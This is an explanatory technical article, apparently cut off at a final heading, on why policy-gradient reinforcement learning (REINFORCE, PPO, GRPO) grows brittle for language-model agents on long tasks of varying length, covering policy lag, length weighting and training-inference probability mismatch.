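# Why policy-gradient reinforcement learning becomes brittle when language-model agents work on long tasks of varying length

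## How policy gradients train language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps. It writes text, calls a tool such as a terminal or search engine, receives the result and continues. Developers first pre-train the model, a neural network, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, and usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training code adjusts the network's weights to make the outputs that led to a high score more probable. Policy-gradient methods are by far the most common way to compute that adjustment for language models, as Wolfe notes in an overview of the field. The three that matter most here are REINFORCE, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group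 relative policy optimization).

This last stage used to take far less compute than pre-training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, used about 5 percent as many GPU-hours as its pre-training. For Beam, which the company Reflection released in October 2026, the figure is above 170 percent. Its reinforcement learning took four weeks on some 10,500 processors and included more than 100 million attempts. GPU-hours exaggerate the shift a little, because generating text uses the hardware less fully than pre-training does. Lambert calls reinforcement learning at the frontier "mostly an engineering, stability, and throughput problem". A training run that collapses in its third week, or leaves half its processors idle, is now very expensive.

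### A task and its trajectory

An agent might be trained to fix a bug in an open-source code library. The prompt contains the bug report, and the model has a terminal inside a copy of the project. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and a search command, and the terminal returns a list of files. The model opens one, changes a function, runs the project's tests, gets an error message, changes the function again and signals that it has finished. Hidden tests then run on the repaired code. The reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model built for such tasks, describes training on more than 10,000 real software-engineering environments, along with terminal tasks and multi-step search problems.

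Some vocabulary follows from the example. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the language model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token; $\theta$ stands for its weights. One stretch of model output plus the environment's response makes a turn. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) sets the rest out compactly. At turn $t$ the policy emits an action $a_t$, such as a block of code, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the output of running it. After $T$ turns the full record is the trajectory

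$$\tau = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T),$$

and a test of the environment's final state gives it a single reward $R(\tau)$, either 0 or 1. The length of the trajectory is its horizon. One can count it in turns or in tokens, and the two counts differ enormously, since a single turn may hold thousands of tokens.

In earlier reinforcement learning on language models, the model gave one response to a prompt, a scoring model rated it, and the episode ended. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a degenerate decision problem with a horizon of one turn. An agent's actions, by contrast, change its environment, and the agent sees only part of that environment at any moment. It can receive rewards along the way, but in the bug example, and in much of current practice, it receives a single reward at the end.

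### From a reward to a gradient

Training aims to maximize the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, which is the success rate when the reward is 0 or 1. Gradients cannot pass through a terminal or a test suite, so REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, differentiates the probabilities of trajectories rather than the reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation, which takes three steps.

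Write the objective as a sum over all possible trajectories, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Only $p_\theta(\tau)$ depends on the weights. Since $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the gradient of the sum is itself an expectation:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) \right].$$

Now split up the probability of a trajectory. It is a product of the policy's probabilities for each token $y_k$ that the model wrote, given everything in its context $h_k$ up to that point, and the environment's probabilities for each observation. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms contain no $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. What remains is

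$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(\tau) \sum_k \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k) \right].$$

In practice, the training code samples a batch of trajectories. For each token the model wrote, it computes the change in the weights that would make that token more probable, scales the change by the reward for the whole trajectory, and averages the results over the batch. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy, because the batch contains only a tiny fraction of the possible trajectories and because a reward that is either 0 or 1 varies widely between them.

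Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward reduces the noise. The update then uses $R(\tau) - b$ in place of $R(\tau)$, and the average stays the same because, at any point in the text,

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always sum to one, so pushing them all up equally has no effect. This reasoning holds for any baseline that does not depend on the token sampled at that point.

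Suppose a model chooses between a fix that works (reward 1) and one that fails (reward 0), with even odds, and one parameter sets the log-odds of the good fix. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the good fix and −0.5 for the bad one. Without a baseline, a sampled success gives an update of 0.5 and a sampled failure gives 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a success gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25, and a failure gives (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. In this example, the baseline removes all the noise without changing the average update, and the model now learns from failures as well as successes.

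A good baseline $b$ is close to the expected reward from the current point onward. Subtracting it from the actual reward from that point gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action or a trajectory did than average. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) writes the variance of the gradient as a product of two factors, the size of the log-probability gradients and the variance of the reward signal after the baseline is subtracted. The baseline affects only the second factor, so the large log-probability gradients of rare tokens stay large whatever the choice of $b$. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns against assuming that noise grows with the horizon at a fixed rate, because the variance depends on how the gradients of different tokens correlate, on the baseline and on the mix of trajectories.

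### PPO: several updates from one batch

REINFORCE uses each batch for one update and throws it away, which is wasteful when generating the batch was the costly part. Taking more steps on the same data is risky, though. After the first step the weights are no longer those that produced the data, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, observed that further steps often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO, their remedy, tracks how far each token's probability has moved since sampling,

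$$\rho_k = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid h_k)},$$

and maximizes a clipped objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_k\left[ \min\left( \rho_k A_k,\ \text{clip}(\rho_k,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_k \right) \right].$$

Here $A_k$ is the advantage of token $k$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number, typically 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time and has a positive advantage. Its gradient raises that probability until it reaches 0.12, where $\rho_k$ is 1.2 and the gradient becomes zero. If the advantage is negative, the gradient lowers the probability only to 0.08. The minimum makes the clip one-sided, so if an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the gradient remains nonzero and can move it back.

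Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at 0.2. Without clipping or any other restraint, it was −0.39, largely because one robot ended up performing far worse than it had at the start.

PPO estimates advantages with a critic, a second network that predicts future reward from a partial trajectory. The clip often has no effect in language-model training, because many developers take only one gradient step per batch. In that case $\rho_k$ equals 1 throughout and PPO reduces to REINFORCE with a baseline. Lambert gives the example of Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers took four passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. All of this assumes that the policy in the denominator of $\rho_k$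 is the one that generated the text.

### GRPO: the group as baseline

A critic for a language model is usually another model of about the same size, and training it is awkward when only the last token gets a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped it. GRPO, the method that paper introduced, samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same prompt and uses the group's own average as the baseline. Attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

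$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

and every token in the attempt gets the same $A_i$. These advantages go into PPO's clipped objective, averaged first over the tokens of each attempt and then over the group:

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|\tau_i|} \sum_{k=1}^{|\tau_i|} \min\left( \rho_{i,k} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,k},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \right),$$

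where $|\tau_i|$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in attempt $i$. The original version also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model; many later recipes for reasoning models leave that out.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the bug and only one passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the successful attempt deviates from it by 0.75 and each failure by −0.25. Dividing these deviations by the standard deviation, √0.1875 or about 0.433, gives an advantage of about +1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. (Code that computes the standard deviation with $G-1$, as Lambert's sample implementation does, gets 0.5 instead, and so advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.) Every token of the successful attempt becomes more probable, including any mistake the model made and later repaired, while every token of the three failures becomes less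 probable, including the search command that found the right file. If all four attempts had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

Dividing by the standard deviation is disputed because it inflates the advantages of prompts where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division. The successful attempt then gets an advantage of 0.75 and the three failed ones get −0.25. These are three quarters of the values from comparing each attempt with the average of the other three (1 and −1/3). Lambert points out that without the division, a hard problem that one attempt in many has solved counts for less, though it may be the most useful example in the batch.

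GRPO was built for mathematics problems, with 64 attempts per question and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. The method also allows longer answers, but it gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is a cruder approximation for a long debugging session with many commands than for a thousand tokens of algebra.

### Why tool outputs stay out of the loss

A trajectory is one long sequence of tokens, some written by the model and some returned by the environment. The environment's terms drop out in the REINFORCE derivation, so the training code uses a mask with a 1 or 0 for each token. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, assigns 1 to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and 0 to tool results and retrieved passages. Tokens marked 0 stay in the context, where later tokens depend on them, but they contribute nothing to the loss or the probability ratios.

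Without the mask, a successful attempt would also train the model to predict the terminal's replies. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, notes that the model would then earn credit for memorizing the rows of a particular database. Removing the mask can also make training unstable. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports large spikes in the gradient when the environment returns unexpected text without a mask in place. *Tool-Star* (2025) found that removing the mask quickly drove the reward down to −1 in an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model that used several tools. Earlier work with a single tool had suggested the opposite, and the paper's tentative explanation is that feedback from several tools makes training less stable.

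The rule applies only to the reinforcement-learning loss. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) compared two versions of the supervised stage that comes before reinforcement learning, one that trained on the agent's commands alone and one that also trained on terminal outputs. Training on commands alone left the model worse at predicting terminal outputs than the base model, and it also did worse in the GRPO stage that followed. Knowing what a terminal is likely to return seems useful, although a policy gradient is a bad way to teach it.

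### On-policy, off-policy and the importance weight

The expectation in the REINFORCE formula is over trajectories sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the policy that the update changes. Learning from these trajectories is called on-policy, while learning from trajectories that any other policy produced, including an older version of the same model, is called off-policy.

Off-policy data needs a correction. If a policy $\mu$ produced the trajectories, one can still estimate averages under $\pi_\theta$ by multiplying each sample by its importance weight, the learner's probability for the sample divided by the probability under the policy that produced it. If the learner gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the sampler gave it 0.2, the token turns up too rarely in the data, and a weight of 1.5 makes up for it. For a whole trajectory the environment's probabilities appear above and below the line and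 cancel, as the documentation of verl, an open-source training library, shows:

$$\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_k \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)}{\mu(y_k \mid h_k)}.$$

PPO's ratio $\rho_k$ is one factor of this product, with the old policy as $\mu$. PPO and GRPO apply each factor only to its own token instead of multiplying the factors together. This keeps the weights manageable but makes the correction inexact. When the two policies differ a lot, exact weights can become huge and make the estimate very noisy, so most methods cap or clip the weights and accept some bias.

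### Two engines and two schedules

Developers mostly can't avoid off-policy data, because large training systems consist of two separate pieces of software. A rollout engine such as vLLM generates trajectories quickly (sampling a trajectory is called a "rollout"), and a training engine such as FSDP computes the updates and sends the new weights to the rollout engine. Even with identical weights, the two engines assign slightly different probabilities to the same text because they do the arithmetic differently. The schedule on which they run can add a much larger difference.

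In synchronous training, the rollout engine finishes a whole batch and the training engine updates the weights before the next batch starts. Every trajectory therefore comes from the latest weights, which *WAR* (2026) argues makes training more stable and bugs easier to reproduce. However, most of the processors sit idle while they wait for the slowest trajectory in the batch to finish. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which documents a production training system, notes that this waiting takes up a large part of each batch on tasks with tools and long contexts.

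Asynchronous training lets both engines run at once on separate processors. The training engine takes whichever trajectories have finished, and the rollout engine pauses only to load new weights. A slow trajectory no longer delays the rest, but the policy has changed by the time it finishes. The policy lag is the number of weight updates between sampling a trajectory and training on it. *DORA* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a fixed maximum lag $K$, together with an importance ratio whose denominator is computed with the policy version that generated each trajectory.

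Asynchronous training can save a lot of time. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on long, tool-using mathematics tasks with a lag of two updates and matched the synchronous run's best accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105. They needed their own correction method, VCPO, to do this. With a more common correction, which caps one importance weight per sequence, the gradient spiked and the run collapsed. Even so, hardly anyone running agents at scale seems willing to give up the speed. The developers of GLM-5 chose fully asynchronous training because synchronous training left their GPUs idle for so long, and *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports stable runs at lags of four and eight updates.

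### Three complaints and four responses

Critics make three complaints about policy gradients on long agentic tasks. First, attempts vary so much in duration that any method that must wait for a full group of them wastes hardware. Hu and colleagues raise this objection against GRPO. Second, the policy that generates the attempts always differs slightly from the policy that learns from them. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, shows that the classical bounds on the resulting error grow with the square of the sequence length, so they guarantee nothing on long sequences. Third, too few attempts are informative. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) applied GRPO to a small model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Full successes stayed below 27 percent of the samples, and the 39 to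 47 percent that partly succeeded received the same zero reward as complete failures.

The most direct response is to make the two engines give the same probabilities for the same weights. Other researchers accept the mismatch and correct the gradient for it by reweighting, clipping or discarding the samples it affects most. A third group gives denser feedback. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026), for example, rewards progress on each segment of a solution. The last response is to move to off-policy learning altogether. The Harvard CS 2824 lecture slides *regressing rewards* justify this on the ground that real training systems are rarely on-policy anyway.

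## What widely varying trajectory lengths do to training

Some agent attempts last seconds and others last hours, according to MiniMax's *Forge*, which describes the company's training system. This range causes problems for policy-gradient training. If one attempt takes two hours, synchronous training leaves hardware idle for most of that time waiting for it to finish, and asynchronous training learns from text that a much older version of the policy generated.

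### Waiting for the slowest attempt

Suppose a synchronous system runs 64 attempts at once, each in its own slot. Sixty-three take 10 minutes and one takes two hours. The slots do 63 × 10 + 120 = 750 minutes of work in the 64 × 120 = 7,680 minutes they are available, so they are busy about 10 percent of the time. Adding slots doesn't shorten the wait, because the longest attempt still takes two hours.

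The waste is smaller when each slot works through several attempts, but it can still be large. The blog post *Asynchronous RL for Reasoning Models* simulates 512 reasoning attempts on 128 slots, with a median length of 1,638 tokens and a cap of 32,768. The slots were busy only 38 percent of the time, even though the simulated scheduler was given every length in advance, which no real scheduler is. Generation also takes up most of the training time. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) gives its share as more than 90 percent for Baidu's ERNIE 5.0.

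In GRPO, one slow attempt also delays the rest of its group, because no attempt's advantage can be computed until the whole group has finished. Suppose the 64 attempts are split into eight groups of eight. Seven groups are complete after 10 minutes, but in the eighth, seven finished attempts wait another 110 minutes for the slow one. If the system uses other data to update its weights every 10 minutes in the meantime, those seven attempts are about 12 updates old when training uses them. Without the wait, they could have been one update old.

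Larger groups are more likely to contain a slow attempt. If one attempt in 64 is slow, at random, 12 percent of groups of eight contain a slow one, and 22 percent of groups of 16. The real figures are probably lower, since *Seer* (2025) found that lengths within a group correlate, so slow attempts cluster in the same groups. In *QwenGyre* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on a 122-billion-parameter model learning to build whole software repositories from written specifications. The average attempt took 1.93 hours, but the slowest of the 16 attempts at each task took 2.96 hours on average. For nearly one task in ten, the slowest attempt took at least four hours.

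Some engineers try to shorten the tail while keeping training synchronous. Many systems send an attempt to the back of the queue each time a tool returns a result, so an attempt with 100 turns queues 100 times. *Heddle* (2026) instead predicts which attempts will be long, revises the predictions as they proceed, and runs those attempts first. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) points out that lengths change as the policy learns, so such predictions also have to be adjusted during training. *Seer* uses speculative decoding, in which a cheap method guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them together. These methods speed up the model's side of an attempt, but they don't speed up a test suite that takes an hour to run.

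### Long attempts arrive late, or never

Asynchronous training removes the wait for the batch, and allowing a small lag gives most of the speedup. *Asynchronous RL for Reasoning Models* quotes throughput figures for AReaL, an asynchronous training system: about 129,000 tokens per second with no lag, 269,000 with a maximum lag of one update, 357,000 with two, and 382,000 with sixteen.

Policy lag falls mostly on long trajectories. If the policy updates every 10 minutes, a 10-minute trajectory is one update old when it ends, and a two-hour trajectory is 12 updates old. The long tasks that agent training is meant to teach therefore supply the stalest data, and the error from policy lag compounds over their many tokens. A system that discards data more than eight updates old would discard every two-hour trajectory.

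Varying lengths also create a selection effect, because short attempts finish first and fill the early batches. If each of the same 64 slots is refilled as soon as its attempt ends, and one new attempt in 64 takes two hours, the training engine receives roughly 700 short attempts by minute 120, the earliest that a long one can finish. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describe early batches full of short samples, and the latter adds that hard tasks then cluster in later batches and make the gradient oscillate. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that the model could learn a spurious link between length and reward.

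If the system eventually uses every attempt, this bias fades after the start, because long attempts begin to finish at the same rate as they are launched. Cancelling unfinished attempts makes the bias permanent. Training for *T1* (2026), an agent that works in a terminal, starts more attempts than it needs, accepts the first full batch and cancels the rest. In one step, 48 of 561 attempts were cancelled. Shuffling the tasks beforehand doesn't help, because the selection happens afterwards. Rewarding partial progress doesn't help either, because cancelled attempts are never scored. The paper keeps the practice for its speed and calls its effect on long tasks an open trade-off.

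Other developers give up some of the speed. MiniMax queues its attempts in the order they started and lets the training engine take any finished one from the oldest 30 percent. That window moves forward only as training uses up the attempts at the front, so short attempts can't get far ahead of older ones. Solar Open 2's system generates several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, sorts them by length and draws each batch from the whole range of lengths. DeepSeek's system can discard some of the short attempts that finish first, which wastes finished work but keeps the model from overfitting to them.

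### How much each token counts

Once a batch is ready, the training code has to combine attempts of very different lengths into one gradient. A simple example is two failed attempts with the same negative advantage, one of 1,000 tokens and one of 50,000, considered apart from the rest of their group.

| Method | Weight of each token in the short attempt | Weight of each token in the long attempt | Long attempt's share of the total |
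|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: average within each attempt, then across attempts | 1/2,000 | 1/100,000 | 50% |
| DAPO: average over all tokens | 1/51,000 | 1/51,000 | 98% |
| Dr. GRPO: divide by a fixed constant *C* | 1/*C* | 1/*C* | 98% |

GRPO divides each attempt's loss by its length. If two failed attempts have the same advantage and one is 50 times longer, the update pushes each of its tokens down 50 times less. Among successes, the same rule favors short attempts, whose tokens get a larger push up. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, weights all tokens equally, but one long failure can then dominate the batch's update. Dr. GRPO also weights tokens equally but divides by a constant, so a batch of long attempts produces a larger update. The REINFORCE formula sums over tokens without dividing by length. Dividing that sum by a constant only rescales it, whereas dividing each attempt by its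 own length changes what the gradient optimizes.

The derivation thus favors Dr. GRPO, and one experiment on agents supports this choice. In *AsyncWebRL*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use websites from screenshots. Their version of GRPO divides by the number of turns. Failed attempts averaged 12.5 turns, mostly because the agent reached its limit, and successful ones averaged 5.1, so the division weakened the penalty on a failed token by a factor of about 2.4. Attempts grew longer during training. The notes that the agent carried from turn to turn also grew, until its output per turn was about a third longer. When they divided by a constant instead, attempts became shorter and the success rate stayed about the same. Telling the model in the prompt to compress its notes reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Bai and colleagues ran each configuration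 only once.

Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with averaging over all tokens producing longer responses than averaging within each attempt. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with a Python tool, using both methods from the same checkpoint. After about 150 updates with averaging within each attempt, the mean response length was 2,518 tokens, and 17.2 percent of responses hit the length limit. With averaging over all tokens, the mean was 3,947 tokens and 45.3 percent hit the limit, up from 18.8 percent at the checkpoint. The reward had barely moved, from 0.430 to 0.403, so anyone watching only the reward would have missed the problem.

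Their explanation turns on the baseline. They subtract the average reward of the whole batch, so the advantages sum to zero. If every token counts equally, though, each advantage gets multiplied by its attempt's length, and the weights sum to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(R, T)}{\bar{T}},$$

the covariance of reward and length divided by the mean length. Suppose half the attempts succeed in 1,000 tokens and half fail in 3,000. The failures supply three quarters of the tokens at an advantage of −0.5, the successes one quarter at +0.5, and the total is −0.25. Over very many on-policy batches this surplus of downward pushes should cancel, for the same reason that a baseline does no harm, but a real batch is small and the data is often stale.

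GRPO computes its baseline from attempts at the same prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that when those attempts have similar lengths, the positive and negative updates roughly balance within each group. That could explain why weighting every token equally worked for Bai and colleagues, who used group baselines. An experiment that tested each baseline with each kind of averaging would settle the question. For now, it seems unwise to choose a baseline without considering the kind of averaging, or the reverse.

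### Changing the weights in mid-attempt

One way to reduce the waiting is to let an attempt span more than one round of generation. With partial rollouts, the method of *APRIL* (2025), the system ends a round once it has enough finished attempts and resumes the unfinished ones in a later round. ERNIE 5.0's developers found that this method also fed shorter, usually easier examples into training first. They replaced it with a larger pool of attempts in progress, designed to keep the mix of lengths unbiased.

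*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) goes further and never ends the round. After each training update, the rollout engine pauses briefly, loads the new weights and continues every unfinished sequence. The first tokens of the two-hour attempt above would still be 12 updates old at the end, but the last ones would be nearly current. The model also keeps its cached computations for the earlier text, which come from older weights, because recomputing them brought the output only slightly closer to the current policy's.

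They tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model with 17,000 mathematics problems and 128 GPUs. They compared PipelineRL with a system that alternates between generating enough data for several updates and performing those updates. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as that system did with 32 updates per round, the largest number that trained stably; training diverged with 64. They estimated the slower system's speed from a smaller setup. Some of PipelineRL's tokens lagged by more than 50,000 samples, or about 49 updates. Even so, by a standard measure of how much the importance weights vary, its data as a whole was about as close to on-policy as the other system's with eight updates per round, presumably because most tokens were much fresher.

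*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also found that this design consistently beat alternating between generation and training. It raised both the level at which performance plateaued and the speed of reaching it, which few other design choices did. *Li²SAO* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents with up to 300 turns per attempt and loads new weights between turns. Piché and colleagues expect agents to benefit, but note that with enough hardware, the environment's delays become the limit. A GRPO group is still incomplete until its last attempt finishes, even if recent weights generated that attempt's final tokens.

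### One attempt per prompt

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, abolish the group. Their method, SAO, makes one attempt at each prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. The baseline then has to come from a critic, and much of their work goes into making the critic reliable. They give it extra training beforehand, update it twice for every policy update and freeze its attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable. They also spare it from predicting tool outputs. The usual one-step estimate compares the critic's values at two neighboring tokens, and after a command the next token belongs to the terminal. SAO skips ahead to the model's next action:

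$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{first token of next action}) - V(\text{last token of this action}),$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction, $r$ any reward received in between and $\gamma$ a discount factor.

The comparison of SAO with GRPO used a 30-billion-parameter model and 128 attempts per batch for both methods. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, plain GRPO reached 84.2 percent and collapsed after about 160 updates. Adding SAO's rule for ignoring tokens whose probability had shifted too far raised GRPO's score to 93.5 percent, and the full SAO method reached 97.3. Most of the improvement over plain GRPO on AIME therefore came from the rule, and a smaller part came from dropping GRPO's groups of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, GRPO with the rule raised the score from 23.0 to 27.0 percent, and SAO raised it to 29.8. The published comparisons report accuracy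 but not hours saved. SAO has since been used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

Whether the critic is necessary is less clear. When Hou and colleagues replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, the AIME score fell to 79.8 percent. Yet Hu and colleagues use no critic, only the average of the current batch. They compared running 128 prompts once each with running 32 prompts four times each, using the same loss, data and lag on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Over about 3,900 updates, the two differed by no more than half a percentage point on average. They concede that a critic might do better on tasks with many turns, where it can distinguish good turns from bad ones. Both results suggest that the problem of waiting within groups is specific to GRPO and not common to policy gradients in general.

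### Moving the processors

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba keep groups of 16 and reduce idle hardware time directly. Ordinary asynchronous training assigns a fixed set of processors to each engine, so the training processors sit idle when attempts run long. QwenGyre divides the processors into blocks that can do either job. As attempts finish, it switches blocks to training one at a time, as long as the remaining blocks can serve every unfinished attempt. Requests from agents that are still running go to another block, and the agents continue. A switch takes less than nine seconds on average.

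The largest test trained Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, to build repositories. QwenGyre completed 48 updates in 75.4 hours. A system that moved all its processors between the two jobs together took 91.5 hours, and asynchronous training with a fixed split took 134.6. Training scores were similar across the three, and the model's success rate rose from 52.5 to 58.5 percent.

Attempts this long also complicate averaging, because an agent may hand work to sub-agents or compress its own history, so one attempt can produce several trajectories. QwenGyre trains on at most five per attempt, counts shared text once and averages within the attempt, so that attempts with many sub-agents don't get extra weight. On the 122-billion-parameter model, using five trajectories gave the same training scores as using all of them and took 25 percent less computing time for the gradients. Using only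 the main trajectory gave lower scores.

When an attempt hits its time limit, QwenGyre scores whatever the agent has built so far. This kept in training 6.25 percent of the smaller model's attempts, which a stricter system might have marked as failures or dropped. QwenGyre still drops an attempt that uses up its overall time budget without a valid score. That happened to fewer than 1 percent of the smaller model's attempts, but for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, it happened to the longest attempt in 38.2 percent of the tasks with complete timing records.

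## How small probability errors compound over a long trajectory

The policy that generates the text would differ from the policy that learns from it even if every attempt arrived on time. The two policies assign almost the same probability to most tokens. But an agent's trajectory can contain tens of thousands of tokens that the model wrote, and the exact correction multiplies together the ratios of the two policies' probabilities for all of them, so errors well below one percent per token can compound into an enormous factor.

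### Where the differences come from

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects a sum. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, 257 has no exact representation and rounds down to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Processors split long sums into pieces that run in parallel, and the split determines the order. Most processors keep extra digits for intermediate sums, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

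The rollout engine and the training engine group the additions in their calculations differently. Wang (2026) explains in *LLM RL Training-Rollout Mismatch* that the training engine processes a whole trajectory in one pass, while the rollout engine adds one token at a time to cached results, and that the two divide the model among processors differently. The number of other requests in a batch can also change the result. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two engines assigned similar probabilities to most of these words, but after "states" the training engine gave the highest probability, 56 percent, to a colon and a line break instead of "that".

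Many developers widen the gap deliberately by generating text with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. With 16-bit generation the engines differed by less than 0.001 nats per token, and with 8-bit generation by about 0.02. (A nat is a unit of difference between natural logarithms, so 0.02 nats is a change of about 2 percent in a probability.)

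Mixture-of-experts models are more fragile than ordinary dense models. A small router network picks a few sub-networks, called experts, to process each token. If two experts score almost equally, a rounding error can change which one is picked, and the output then changes abruptly. Li and colleagues, in their paper on trust region masking, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.9 in the rollout engine and 0.001 in the training engine. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports small, bounded errors in a dense model but a few huge ones in a mixture-of-experts model. The largest errors grew as the engines chose different experts at more layers.

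Policy lag adds a difference in the weights themselves. As before, $\mu$ generated the text and $\pi_\theta$ is the learner. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stand for the training engine's probabilities at the weights the rollout engine used. The logarithm of a token's importance weight $\rho_k$ then splits exactly in two:

$$\log \rho_k = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid h_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid h_k)}}_{\text{from policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_k \mid h_k)}{\mu(y_k \mid h_k)}}_{\text{training-inference mismatch}}.$$

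When Li, Zhou and Lan left the rollout engine on its initial weights for 40 updates, the lag term grew a hundredfold, while the mismatch from 8-bit generation stayed flat. *Beyond Precision* (2026), however, reports that the size of the mismatch depends on how training has changed the weights, and that smaller updates suppress it. Forty updates may be too few for this dependence to appear.

Some differences are bookkeeping errors. The rollout engine may report probabilities computed before it excluded unlikely tokens, or the training code may convert text back into tokens and get a different sequence. Developers can remove these errors by recording the sampled tokens and the probabilities used to sample them.

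### Why synchronous training is off-policy too

Synchronous training removes policy lag from the first update on each batch, but the mismatch between engines remains. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out that this mismatch makes nominally on-policy training off-policy, because the code applies the REINFORCE formula to trajectories sampled from $\mu$ instead of $\pi_\theta$.

PPO's ratio may not show a mismatch between the generation and training engines. In many systems, the training engine recomputes the old probabilities instead of using the ones recorded during generation. With one update per batch, every ratio is then exactly 1, however much their probabilities differ.

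The mismatch also breaks the argument that a baseline does no harm. That argument holds only for tokens sampled from $\pi_\theta$. With tokens from $\mu$, a constant advantage $c$ contributes

$$\sum_y \mu(y)\, c\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = -c\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta),$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A constant that should have no effect now pulls the learner toward the rollout engine's distribution if it is positive, and pushes it away if it is negative. GRPO's advantages average zero over a prompt's attempts, but not at each point within them. Once an agent has found the right file, its expected advantage from there on is positive.

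In Li, Zhou and Lan's experiments on number puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 46.5 percent accuracy with on-policy training but only 26.4 percent with uncorrected training on 8-bit generations. Subtracting this one term restored accuracy to 46.5 percent.

### Correcting the whole trajectory

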